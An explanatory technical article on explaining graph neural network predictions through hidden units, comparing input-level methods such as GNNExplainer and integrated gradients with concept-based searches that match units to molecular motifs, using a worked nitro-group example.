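# Explaining Graph Neural Networks by Their Hidden Units

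## What are the hidden units of a graph neural network, and what would it mean to explain a prediction by them?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and each node has a list of numbers called its node features. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the features give the type of each atom. In Cora, a common test dataset for GNNs, the nodes are 2,708 documents, the edges are citations between them, and each document has 1,433 features that record its words. A GNN may predict a label for every node, such as the subject of a document, or one label for the whole graph, such as whether a compound causes mutations.

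Predictions of this kind often depend on motifs, small subgraphs that recur across graphs. Examples include a triangle, a ring of carbon atoms, and a nitro group, which is a nitrogen with two oxygens attached. The network isn't given a list of motifs. If its prediction depends on the nitro group, its hidden layers, between input and output, compute numbers that mark the group. A hidden layer is made up of hidden units, which many papers call neurons or channels.

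Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) observe in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* that most research on explaining GNNs reports which nodes or edges mattered, but not which features the network formed internally. An explanation by hidden units accounts for a prediction in terms of the numbers computed inside the network.

### Message passing

For every node of the input graph, each hidden unit has one number, its activation at that node. To get from one layer to the next, each node updates its activations from its own and its neighbours' current ones. This step is message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were variants of it. In the somewhat more general form that He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, use, the update is

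h′(v) = U( h(v), ⊕ M( h(u), e(u,v) ) )

Here h(v) is the list of activations at node v, and h′(v) is the list at the same node one layer later. The index u runs over the neighbours of v, and e(u,v) holds any features of the edge, such as the bond type. The function M turns each neighbour's activations into a message. The operation ⊕ combines the messages using a sum, mean, minimum or maximum, so the result doesn't depend on their order. The function U then computes the new activations from the old ones and the combined message. Before the first layer, h(v) is the node features. Training sets the weights inside M and U.

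Three layer types come up again and again:

- GCN, the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*: each node adds up its own and its neighbours' activations, scaled down according to how many neighbours the two nodes have, and then applies a weight matrix and a nonlinear function.
- GIN, the graph isomorphism network of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*: each node adds the plain sum of its neighbours' activations to (1 + ε) times its own, and a small multilayer network processes the result.
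- GAT, the graph attention network of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*: each node takes a weighted sum over itself and its neighbours, with weights that the layer computes from the activations at both ends of the edge.

The operation used to combine neighbours' features limits what any unit can respond to. Xu and colleagues show that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours, a mean only their proportions, and a maximum only which kinds occur. If a network takes the maximum and its features encode only atom types, a nitrogen bonded to one carbon and two oxygens gets the same combined message as a nitrogen bonded to one carbon and one oxygen, so no unit can distinguish a nitro group from a nitroso group. Gilmer and colleagues point out a related loss in an earlier model for molecules, which summed neighbouring atoms and neighbouring bonds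 separately. After one step, that model cannot distinguish a carbon with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to carbon from one with a single bond to oxygen and a double bond to carbon.

### One unit, many activations

The weights in M and U are the same at every node, so a hidden unit is one formula that the network evaluates at each node. On a graph with sixteen nodes, it yields sixteen activations, which together form a map over the graph. Kipf and Welling borrow the term "feature maps" from image networks, where a filter likewise applies the same weights at every position of the image.

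The comparison with images is limited because, as Pertl and colleagues note, graphs have no fixed coordinate system across inputs. Every image of a given size has a top left corner, but atom number 7 in one molecule has no counterpart in the next. Describing a graph unit therefore requires describing the surroundings of the nodes where it is active.

Those surroundings extend further with each layer. After one layer, a node's activations depend on the node and its neighbours. After two, they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours, whose features reached the neighbours in the first layer. After L layers, only nodes within L steps can affect them, and this region is the node's receptive field. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, therefore treat a node's activations in layer L as a description of the subgraph of radius L around it.

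The molecule 4-nitroaniline is a benzene ring with a nitro group at one end and an amine group, a nitrogen with two hydrogens, at the other. Each group fits into a receptive field of radius 1 around its nitrogen. But an oxygen of the nitro group and a hydrogen of the amine group are seven bonds apart, so an atom's receptive field can contain both complete groups only if the network has at least four layers. In a shallower network, no single activation can indicate that the molecule has both.

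A unit may be unable to respond to a motif even if its receptive field covers it. For example, no unit can distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if all the nodes have the same features. Every node in either graph has two neighbours identical to itself, so all nodes have the same activations in the first layer, and therefore in every later layer. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that message passing cannot distinguish any graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test cannot. This classical test compares graphs by repeatedly relabelling each node according to its neighbours' labels.

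To predict something about a whole graph, the network has to reduce each unit's map to one number. This step, called pooling, usually takes the sum, mean or maximum over all nodes, because the result must not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. The last part of the network, the readout, turns the pooled activations into class scores, often with just one weight for each pair of unit and class. In most designs only the last hidden layer feeds the readout, but Xu and colleagues pool every layer of GIN and pass all the results to the readout, so a unit in the first layer can also affect the score directly.

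### An example by hand

In trained networks the weights are learned and rarely tidy. A network with two hidden units and chosen weights is easier to follow. Its inputs are molecules with every hydrogen atom present as a node, and it ignores bond types. Its units are

a(v) = ReLU( 3·[v is N] + number of O neighbours of v − 4 )

b(v) = ReLU( 3·[v is N] + number of H neighbours of v − 4 )

The bracket equals 1 if v is a nitrogen and 0 otherwise. ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Both formulas are instances of the general update. Here the message is the neighbour's atom type, ⊕ is a sum, and U applies the weights, the constant −4 and the ReLU.

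At the nitro nitrogen of nitroaniline, a(v) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. At the amine nitrogen the sum is 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The other atoms lack the 3 and have no oxygen neighbours, so they also end at 0. The maps of units a and b over the sixteen atoms therefore each contain a single 1, at the nitro group for a and the amine group for b. Other elements do not activate unit a. Even a sulfur with four oxygens reaches only 0 + 4 − 4 = 0. A nitrogen with three oxygens, as in nitroglycerin, gives 2.

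Let a and b, written without an argument, be the sums over all atoms. Suppose the readout adds them with weight 1 each, so the score is y = a + b.

| Molecule | a | b | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nitrobenzene | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aniline (amine only) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nitroaniline | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dinitrobenzene | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Nitroaniline and dinitrobenzene get the same score for different reasons, and the pooled activations show the difference. These activations would change under other kinds of pooling. Max pooling would give dinitrobenzene a = 1, the same as with one nitro group. Mean pooling would give nitroaniline a = 1/16, and a larger molecule with the same two groups would get an even smaller value.

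### Where unit studies came from

Researchers examined individual units in other neural networks long before they turned to graph networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that single neurons in a small trained network encoded interpretable features. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image network and found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns in the deeper ones. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the matching of units in image networks with labelled concepts such as lamps or wheels.

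They also tested whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. They rotated a layer of 256 units, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. This supports treating single units as the things to explain, at least in that network, but it does not show that every unit has a clear meaning.

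*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reported that one of a language model's 4,096 units tracked whether a film review was favourable. A classifier using only that unit got 92.3% of reviews right, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed general methods for finding the neurons that matter for a linguistic property. In 2022, *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, by Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, isolated internal features in the hidden layers of graph networks.

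### Response, dependence and route

The explanation "the score is high because unit a detects the nitro group" contains three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a responds to nitro groups, that the score depends on a, and that information follows a certain path into and out of a.

To find out what a unit responds to, we run many graphs through the network, record the unit's map on each, and look for a description of the nodes where the unit is active. For unit a, the formula shows that this is a nitrogen with at least two oxygens. In a trained network, we have to find the description by comparing the unit's maps with candidate concepts. A concept is a yes-or-no property of nodes, such as "has an oxygen neighbour".

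None of this shows that the prediction depends on the unit. Suppose the example had a third unit c, with the same formula as a but a readout weight of 0. Its map would mark every nitro group perfectly, yet it would have no influence on any score. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found units in trained graph networks that match a concept but contribute little to predictions.

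Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found the same gap in multilingual language models. They ranked neurons by how much grammatical information, such as number or gender, they carry, then altered the top-ranked ones to see whether that feature of the model's output changed. The ranking that best identified the neurons the model used was different from the one that worked best for reading off the information, although the two sets of neurons overlapped. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the point as an objection to network dissection itself and calls for ablation studies.

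Ablation means setting a unit to zero, or to a reference value, and seeing what changes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied an image network that classifies scenes. They removed the 4 units out of 512 that mattered most for the class "ski resort", which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing 20 units lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%, so a claim that a network depends on certain units has to specify which output depends on them.

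In the small network too, a can affect a molecule's score without changing its class. Setting a to zero lowers the score of nitroaniline from 2 to 1 and leaves aniline at 1. If a score of 1 or more counts as positive, nitroaniline stays positive without a, because b is still there.

The route from the units to the prediction can differ even when the units' responses and the prediction's dependence on them are identical. Suppose the readout first computes r = ReLU(a + b) and then sets y = r. Since a and b are never negative, every molecule's score stays the same, and removing a has the same effect as before. But the nitro and amine information now passes through one shared unit, r, so changing r would affect both.

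To study routes, He and colleagues treat the network itself as a graph, with units as its nodes and an edge wherever the output of one unit is part of the input of another. Message passing also moves information between atoms. For example, the oxygen's identity reaches unit a at the nitrogen through the bond between them. A complete diagram would therefore need a copy of every unit for every atom, or 32 copies for the two units on nitroaniline, and each molecule would need its own diagram. He and colleagues keep a single copy of each unit because they want an account that holds across graphs, so their diagram does not show which atoms the information came from.

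## Why can an explanation over nodes and edges not say which units hold a motif?

An input-level explanation of a prediction scores the nodes, edges or features of the input graph. For nitrobenzene, a good explanation marks the nitrogen and its two oxygens. It can be entirely right about these atoms even if no unit inside the network detects nitro groups, because it scores parts of the input, not hidden units.

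### Masks and gradients

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed the first general method for explaining any GNN's predictions. It looks for a small subgraph that is enough to produce the prediction. Formally, if S stands for a subgraph together with its node features, the method seeks the S that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

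H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Because H(Y) is fixed once the network is trained, the task amounts to finding the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain. A graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subsets of edges, far too many to try, so GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The loss it minimises is

−log P( y | A ⊙ σ(M), X )

Here y is the class to explain, and A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each edge and a 0 elsewhere. M holds one trainable number per edge, σ maps these numbers to weights between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. One penalty keeps the sum of the weights small, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. A similar mask selects node features. Finally, the method drops edges with low weights.

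The network with units a and b from the previous section shows what happens. Let m₁ and m₂ be the weights of the two N–O bonds in nitrobenzene. The nitrogen's count of oxygen neighbours becomes m₁ + m₂, so the score is

y = ReLU(3 + m₁ + m₂ − 4) = ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − 1)

When the weights on the two N–O bonds sum to more than 1, raising either weight raises the score. No other bond affects the score. With a mild size penalty, the method keeps these two bonds and removes the rest.

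*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows that this behaviour is fairly general. The best weight for an edge is 1 if raising its weight always raises the score for the predicted class, and 0 if raising it always lowers the score. The condition is strong, but the paper reports that it holds surprisingly often in practice. The mask therefore does not separate edges that count against a prediction from edges that are irrelevant to it.

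GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small network to predict masks for many graphs. This mask predictor takes the GNN's last-layer activations for the two end nodes of each edge and computes the probability of keeping that edge. During training, PGExplainer samples masks using these probabilities, runs the GNN on the masked graphs, and adjusts the predictor to keep the GNN's outputs close to the original ones. The trained predictor can then produce a mask for a new graph without further training. In an example from MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the explanation for the mutagenic molecules is the nitro group.

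A simpler approach is to take the gradient of the score with respect to an input feature or an edge weight, which measures how fast the score changes when that input changes slightly. Gradients can miss inputs that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the function is flat and the gradient is 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

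IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The resulting scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). For nitrobenzene, we can use a baseline in which all node features are 0. At a fraction α of the way to the real molecule, the nitrogen's activation of unit a is ReLU(3α + 2α − 4), which is positive only when α is above 0.8. Over that last fifth of the path, the gradient is 3 for the nitrogen's feature and 1 for each oxygen's. The nitrogen therefore gets 0.6 and the two oxygens get 0.2 each, which add up to the molecule's score of 1.

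### Two networks with the same function

Call the small network A. Its last hidden layer holds a and b, and its score is y = a + b. Now take a network B whose last hidden layer holds two different units:

u(v) = a(v) + 2b(v)

w(v) = 2a(v) + b(v)

Network B can compute these in a single step of message passing if its update function U is a small multilayer network, as in GIN. The values a(v) and b(v) then still occur inside U, but the readout receives only u and w. With sum pooling, the pooled values are u = a + 2b and w = 2a + b, and B's readout computes

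y = (u + w)/3 = (3a + 3b)/3 = a + b

So A and B give the same score to every graph. They also agree when edges have fractional weights, because both start from the same a(v) and b(v). GNNExplainer therefore minimizes the same function of the mask for A and B, and it produces the same explanation for both if it starts from the same mask. Any other method that depends only on how the network maps inputs to outputs also gives A and B the same explanation.

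The readout here is a weighted sum, so a unit's contribution to the score is its pooled activation times its readout weight.

| Molecule | Score | Contributions of a and b in A | Contributions of u and w in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Aniline | 1 | 0 and 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Nitroaniline | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Dinitrobenzene | 2 | 2 and 0 | 2/3 and 4/3 |

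In network A, the nitro group's whole contribution comes from unit a. Setting a to zero lowers nitrobenzene's score from 1 to 0 and does not change aniline's. In network B, both units respond to both groups, and setting w to zero lowers nitrobenzene's score from 1 to 1/3 and aniline's from 1 to 2/3. So unit a holds the nitro group in A, but no single unit holds it in B. An explanation that is identical for both networks cannot show this difference, so it cannot identify which unit, if any, holds the group.

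Measuring unit contributions on nitroaniline alone would not reveal the difference between the two networks either, because the contributions are 1 and 1 in both.

PGExplainer differs in that its mask predictor takes hidden activations as input. It would get a(v) and b(v) from network A but u(v) and w(v) from network B, so the two training runs could end with different masks. Even so, its output is a list of edges, which doesn't identify the units that hold a motif. Nor does a difference between the masks reveal those units. Since a = (2w − u)/3 and b = (2u − w)/3, the predictor's first layer can undo the mixing, so any mask it can produce for A it can also produce for B with the same loss.

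Network B is one of many such alternatives. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. Multiplying the weights into the hidden layer by any invertible matrix Q, and the readout weights by its inverse, leaves the output of these networks unchanged. Network B transforms a and b in the same way, using a Q with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). A ReLU after the mixing would normally change the output by cutting off negative values, but here there are none, because a and b are never negative and all entries of Q are positive.

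This freedom is large enough that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that solved the task while arranging the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. But they also found that linear networks whose weights are as small as the task allows must represent the similarities between inputs in one particular way. Even then, the representation is fixed only up to rotations and reflections, and a rotation changes what each unit responds to.

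Evidence from other kinds of network suggests that the problem arises in practice. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. In one run, a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, was enough to carry the answer to a test task. In another, it took five heads. The two models behaved similarly but not identically, with accuracies of 99% and 97%.

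They built a network with feedback connections and a simple chain whose input-output behaviour matches exactly at a given delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording one interior unit, even with a noisy sensor, gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

### Invariance as a design goal

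Designers of input-level methods often want explanations to be the same for networks like A and B. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, to give identical results for such networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom in two ways. First, the task of dividing credit among inputs is defined without reference to the network's internals. Second, if a network has more weights than its function requires, training may end at either of two settings that compute the same function, depending on the random starting weights. They consider it undesirable for an explanation to depend on which setting training reaches. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that two networks may represent the same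 function but differ greatly in their first layer, and that a method that violates the axiom may report unimportant aspects of the model's structure.

Whether these aspects matter depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which atoms raise a score can ignore the difference between A and B, but someone who wants to know where the network stores the nitro group is asking about that difference.

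Gradients satisfy the axiom because of the chain rule. Let x be one input number, such as the feature that marks an atom as oxygen, and let h_k(v) be the activation of unit k at node v in the last hidden layer. Then

∂y/∂x = Σ_k Σ_v ∂y/∂h_k(v) · ∂h_k(v)/∂x

The sum runs over all units and nodes. For one of the oxygens in nitrobenzene, the terms for the two units are

- in A: 1·1 + 1·0 = 1
- in B: (1/3)·1 + (1/3)·2 = 1

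The terms describe the units, and backpropagation works backwards through the units to compute the total of the terms. The input gradient is only that total, and nobody can recover the terms from the number 1. Integrated gradients adds up many such totals along a path, so it loses the same information.

Some methods pass scores back through the network by rules of their own in place of the gradient. Two well-known ones are DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, and both break the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two functions:

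f = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0, so f and g are equal everywhere. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both functions. DeepLIFT assigns the same values for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Unlike DeepLIFT, SHAP and SmoothGrad satisfy the axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

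A method can break the axiom without its atom scores describing the units. Networks A and B differ only in how they add up a and b, and DeepLIFT treats addition just as the gradient does, so it gives each atom the same score in both networks. Only the scores that DeepLIFT assigns at the last hidden layer, on the way back to the atoms, are different. For nitrobenzene, they are 1 and 0 in A, and 1/3 and 2/3 in B. A user needs to keep these intermediate scores to get a unit-level explanation here.

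### Explaining a unit instead of the output

Masks and gradients can describe units if they are aimed at a unit instead of the network's output. For nitroaniline, the gradients with respect to the weight of each bond are:

| Quantity to explain | Each N–O bond | Each N–H bond |
|---|---|---|
| Score y, in A or B | 1 | 1 |
| Unit a | 1 | 0 |
| Unit b | 0 | 1 |
| Unit u | 1 | 2 |
| Unit w | 2 | 1 |

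The gradients of the score are the same in both networks, but the gradients of the units show that A keeps the two groups apart and B mixes them. So explanations over nodes and edges fail here because they explain the output, not because they are expressed in nodes and edges.

*Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces TAGE, a trained method that can do this. TAGE divides a model into a GNN, which turns a graph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small network that makes the prediction from the embedding. Its mask predictor receives the activations at the ends of each edge and a vector p with one entry for each number in the embedding. Training rewards masks that preserve the parts of the embedding that p selects. If p has a 1 for one embedding number and 0 for all others, the predictor returns a mask for that number alone. To explain a prediction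 instead, TAGE computes p from the gradients of the predicted class's probability with respect to the embedding, with negative gradients set to 0.

TAGE was tested on a five-layer GIN pretrained on two million unlabelled molecules. In drawings of molecules from BACE, a dataset about blocking an enzyme, the masks for two embedding numbers marked different substructures. This is weak evidence that different units respond to different motifs, because the drawings use embedding numbers with high values on the molecules shown, and a mask on one molecule does not establish that the unit responds to the same substructure in others. Even for unit a, a mask over the two N–O bonds of nitroaniline does not show whether the unit needs both oxygens or would also respond to a nitrogen with one.

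TAGE often beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer at finding edges whose removal changed the prediction, although it had no access to the prediction task in training. Xie and colleagues believe this is because different embeddings can lead to similar predictions, so preserving the embedding is a stricter requirement for a mask than preserving only the prediction. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

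### When the atoms are enough

Input-level explanations still suit the questions they were built to answer. A chemist deciding which part of a molecule to alter needs to know which atoms are responsible for the prediction. Networks A and B predict the same effect for every possible alteration, so knowing which one is in use would not change the chemist's decision.

There is also some evidence that the atoms found this way are chemically meaningful. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* applied four gradient-based methods to GNNs that predict how drugs interact with proteins. The methods often picked overlapping sets of drug atoms, and these atoms tended to be in direct contact with the protein.

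Input scores can even expose a fault in a network's design. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a graph network for screening drugs, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically. An input-level method could find this fault because it affected the outputs, which the difference between A and B does not. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave "the logic employed by the network" unaddressed.

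Users of these methods often face more pressing problems than missing units, such as different methods giving different explanations. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) planted known signals in artificial gene networks and measured how much of each explanation fell on the right nodes. When the signal was a central gene and its neighbours, the share was 93% for integrated gradients and 68% for GNNExplainer. On real breast cancer data, integrated gradients concentrated its scores around four known cancer genes, but GNNExplainer did not.

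Explanations over nodes can also be too fine-grained. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026), in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, write that medicinal chemists find scores for single atoms hard to act on. Their solution, which does not involve hidden units, is to turn each molecule into a graph of chemically meaningful fragments before training, so that any existing explanation method scores whole fragments. Networks trained on these graphs matched the test accuracy of atom-level networks, though the graphs were about a fifth of the size.

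Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues object that people are tempted to read everything inside a mask as responsible for the prediction, including a type of node that is just as common outside it. This objection applies even when a reader only wants to know which atoms matter. In nitrobenzene, for example, Network A's last-layer activations are (1, 0) at the nitrogen and (0, 0) at every other atom. PGExplainer's mask predictor therefore receives the same input for the N–C bond as for the two N–O bonds, and has to give all three the same score. A mask that keeps the N–O bonds also keeps a carbon atom, and a reader may conclude that the carbon matters. Such exact ties are less likely in most real networks, which have many more units, but thresholds and imperfect training can also leave irrelevant nodes in a mask.

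In *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues propose finding sets of hidden units that are active together and building the mask from the nodes where this happens. They compared these masks with those of existing methods on molecules labelled for mutagenicity. Removing the part of the molecule under their mask lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.582 on average, against 0.177 for GNNExplainer and 0.157 for PGExplainer. Keeping only the part under the mask lowered it by 0.237, against 0.140 for GNNExplainer and 0.157 for PGExplainer. The masks built from hidden units were therefore better at finding atoms that the prediction needed, but worse at finding a set of atoms that was sufficient for it.

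## How is a single unit matched with a motif?

The hidden units of a trained network have no labels, so researchers describe a unit either by looking at where it is most active or by comparing its activation maps with a list of concepts.

In *Convolutional Networks on Graphs for Learning Molecular Fingerprints*, Duvenaud, Maclaurin and colleagues (2015) trained a graph network to predict how well molecules dissolve in water, then drew the fragments that most activated its most predictive features. The feature that best predicted solubility was most active on fragments with an OH group, a standard sign of solubility. For toxicity, the most predictive feature responded to a sulphur atom attached to an aromatic ring on one dataset and to fused aromatic rings, which are known carcinogens, on another.

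With this approach, nobody has to guess the candidate motifs beforehand. But a person still has to see what the fragments have in common, and the top few fragments don't show which motifs do not activate the unit.

*Interpretable Deep Learning in Drug Discovery* (2019) instead used a list of known toxicophores, substructures that make molecules toxic, and compared them with the hidden units of a network with four layers of 1,024 units. About 290 toxicophores correlated significantly with hidden units. The comparison used only whether each molecule contained a toxicophore, so a unit could correlate with the toxicophore while responding to a different part of the same molecules. A unit's map in a graph network allows a finer comparison.

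### The concept search

Xuanyuan and colleagues made this comparison node by node. They adapted a search that Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas had designed for image and language networks.

The search starts from a list of base concepts that a person has written. A program checks each concept at every node, which gives a mask with a 1 where the concept holds and a 0 elsewhere. The list for MUTAG has fewer than thirty entries, of these kinds:

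- is(N): the node is a nitrogen. There are similar concepts for carbon, oxygen and the four halogens. Hydrogen atoms are not nodes in this dataset.
- next-to(O) and next-to(O,O): the node has at least one, or at least two, oxygen neighbours.
- degree-is(3): the node has exactly three neighbours.
- nb-degree-is(1): the node has a neighbour that itself has exactly one neighbour.

The unit's activation map has to become a mask too. A node counts as active if its activation is above a threshold. Activations differ in scale from unit to unit, so the search tries several thresholds for each pair of unit and concept and keeps the one with the best score.

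Let C be the set of nodes where the concept holds and A the set where the unit is active. The score on one graph is

score = |C ∩ A| / |C ∪ A| × (activation at nodes in both C and A) / (total activation)

The first factor is the intersection over union, the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It treats a barely active node the same as a strongly active one. The second factor corrects for this by lowering the score if the concept doesn't include the nodes where the unit is most active. The published formula has a minus sign and is called a "divergence". Without the sign, a higher number means a better match.

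Suppose a concept holds at nodes 1, 2 and 3, and a unit has activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 at nodes 2, 3 and 4 and 0 elsewhere. With a threshold of 0.1, the two sets share two of four nodes, and 1.4 of the total activation of 1.6 lies inside the concept. The score is 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.44. Other thresholds give other scores:

| Threshold | Active nodes | Intersection over union | Share of activation | Score |
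|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2/4 | 1.4/1.6 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2, 3 | 2/3 | 1.4/1.6 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.8/1.6 | 0.17 |

The final score is the average over all graphs in the dataset, using the same threshold for every graph. If a graph lacks the motif and the unit does not activate on it, both fractions are 0/0. The implementer has to choose a value for this case, and this choice can greatly change the average when the motif is rare.

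A score also depends on which atoms of a motif the mask covers. Unit a in the small network from the first section is active only at the nitrogen of a nitro group. On nitrobenzene, the concept "nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours" scores 1. The concept "atom in a nitro group" scores only 1/3 because it covers three atoms, although the unit detects the whole group as reliably as it detects the nitrogen.

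### Combining concepts

One base concept is rarely enough to describe a motif, so the search joins them with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many possible formulas to try them all. The 27 base concepts and their negations make 54 terms, and there are 54³ × 4 (about 630,000) ways to write a formula with three of them.

The search therefore keeps only a small set of candidates, called the beam. It first scores all single concepts and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of the ten with every base concept or negation, using AND or OR, and keeps the best ten results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a set length. With 54 base concepts and negations, each round scores only 10 × 54 × 2 = 1,080 formulas.

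The shortcut can miss good formulas, because parts that score badly on their own may drop out of the beam before the search joins them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) lists two assumptions typical of such searches, that the concepts in a formula are all different and that a formula grows by one concept at a time.

The second assumption affects even the nitro group. Its most natural description is

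(is(N) AND next-to(O,O)) OR (is(O) AND next-to(N))

This formula joins two pairs, so a search that adds one concept at a time cannot write it in this form. It can write

((is(O) AND next-to(N)) OR next-to(O,O)) AND NOT is(C)

On molecules made of MUTAG's elements, the two formulas have almost the same mask, but the second is harder to recognise as a nitro group. Its last part is there only to exclude carbons with two oxygen neighbours, as in carboxylic acids.

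### What the units matched

Xuanyuan and colleagues applied the search to networks trained on four datasets. Every layer had 64 units, and each network ended with sum pooling and a single layer of readout weights.

| Dataset | What the graphs show | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Molecules, mutagenic or not | 3 GIN layers |
| PROTEINS | Proteins, with nodes of three types | 2 GIN layers |
| IMDB-Binary | Actors who appeared together, in action or romance films | 3 GIN layers |
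| Reddit-Binary | Users who replied to each other, in Q&A or discussion threads | 3 GCN layers |

On MUTAG, unit 11 matched nitro groups and unit 0 matched carbon rings. Unit 22 appeared to respond to atoms that belonged to neither. Unit 28 responded to atoms that have exactly one carbon neighbour and are neither fluorine nor chlorine. At least three units roughly detected nitro groups, with slightly different formulas. Xuanyuan and colleagues attribute such duplicates to the training procedure, which does nothing to make units differ.

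In IMDB-Binary, almost all active units depended on a node's number of neighbours. Unit 21 was active at nodes with at most seven neighbours and unit 12 at nodes with at most five. Despite this similarity, unit 21 strongly indicated action films and unit 12 romance. Many units in this network had a perfect score of 1.

In the Reddit-Binary network, unit 20 matched users with many replies, and unit 46 matched users more than one step away from such a hub. Unit 51 matched a pattern typical of Q&A threads, in which a few users answer many others. In PROTEINS, unit 42 was active where nodes of type A were common and suppressed where type C was common, while unit 12 was active only in regions with many nodes of type C.

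Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten networks each on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, and the scores formed roughly a bell curve, with more units near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. They consider a score of about 0.5 sufficient for a good explanation. But even if the concept covers all of a unit's activation, a score of 0.5 on a graph means that the concept and the unit disagree at half of the nodes where either one applies, so a label with such a score describes the unit only roughly.

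### High scores for empty concepts

A high score can be uninformative too. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, ran the method on two other datasets. On Mutagenicity, another set of molecules, the best formula, "no phosphorus two steps away, or not a nitrogen", scored 0.889 for one class and 0.913 for the other. It is false only for nitrogens with a phosphorus two steps away, so it is true of nearly every atom. On BAMultiShapes, a set of artificial graphs, the formula "at most 16 neighbours" scored 0.999.

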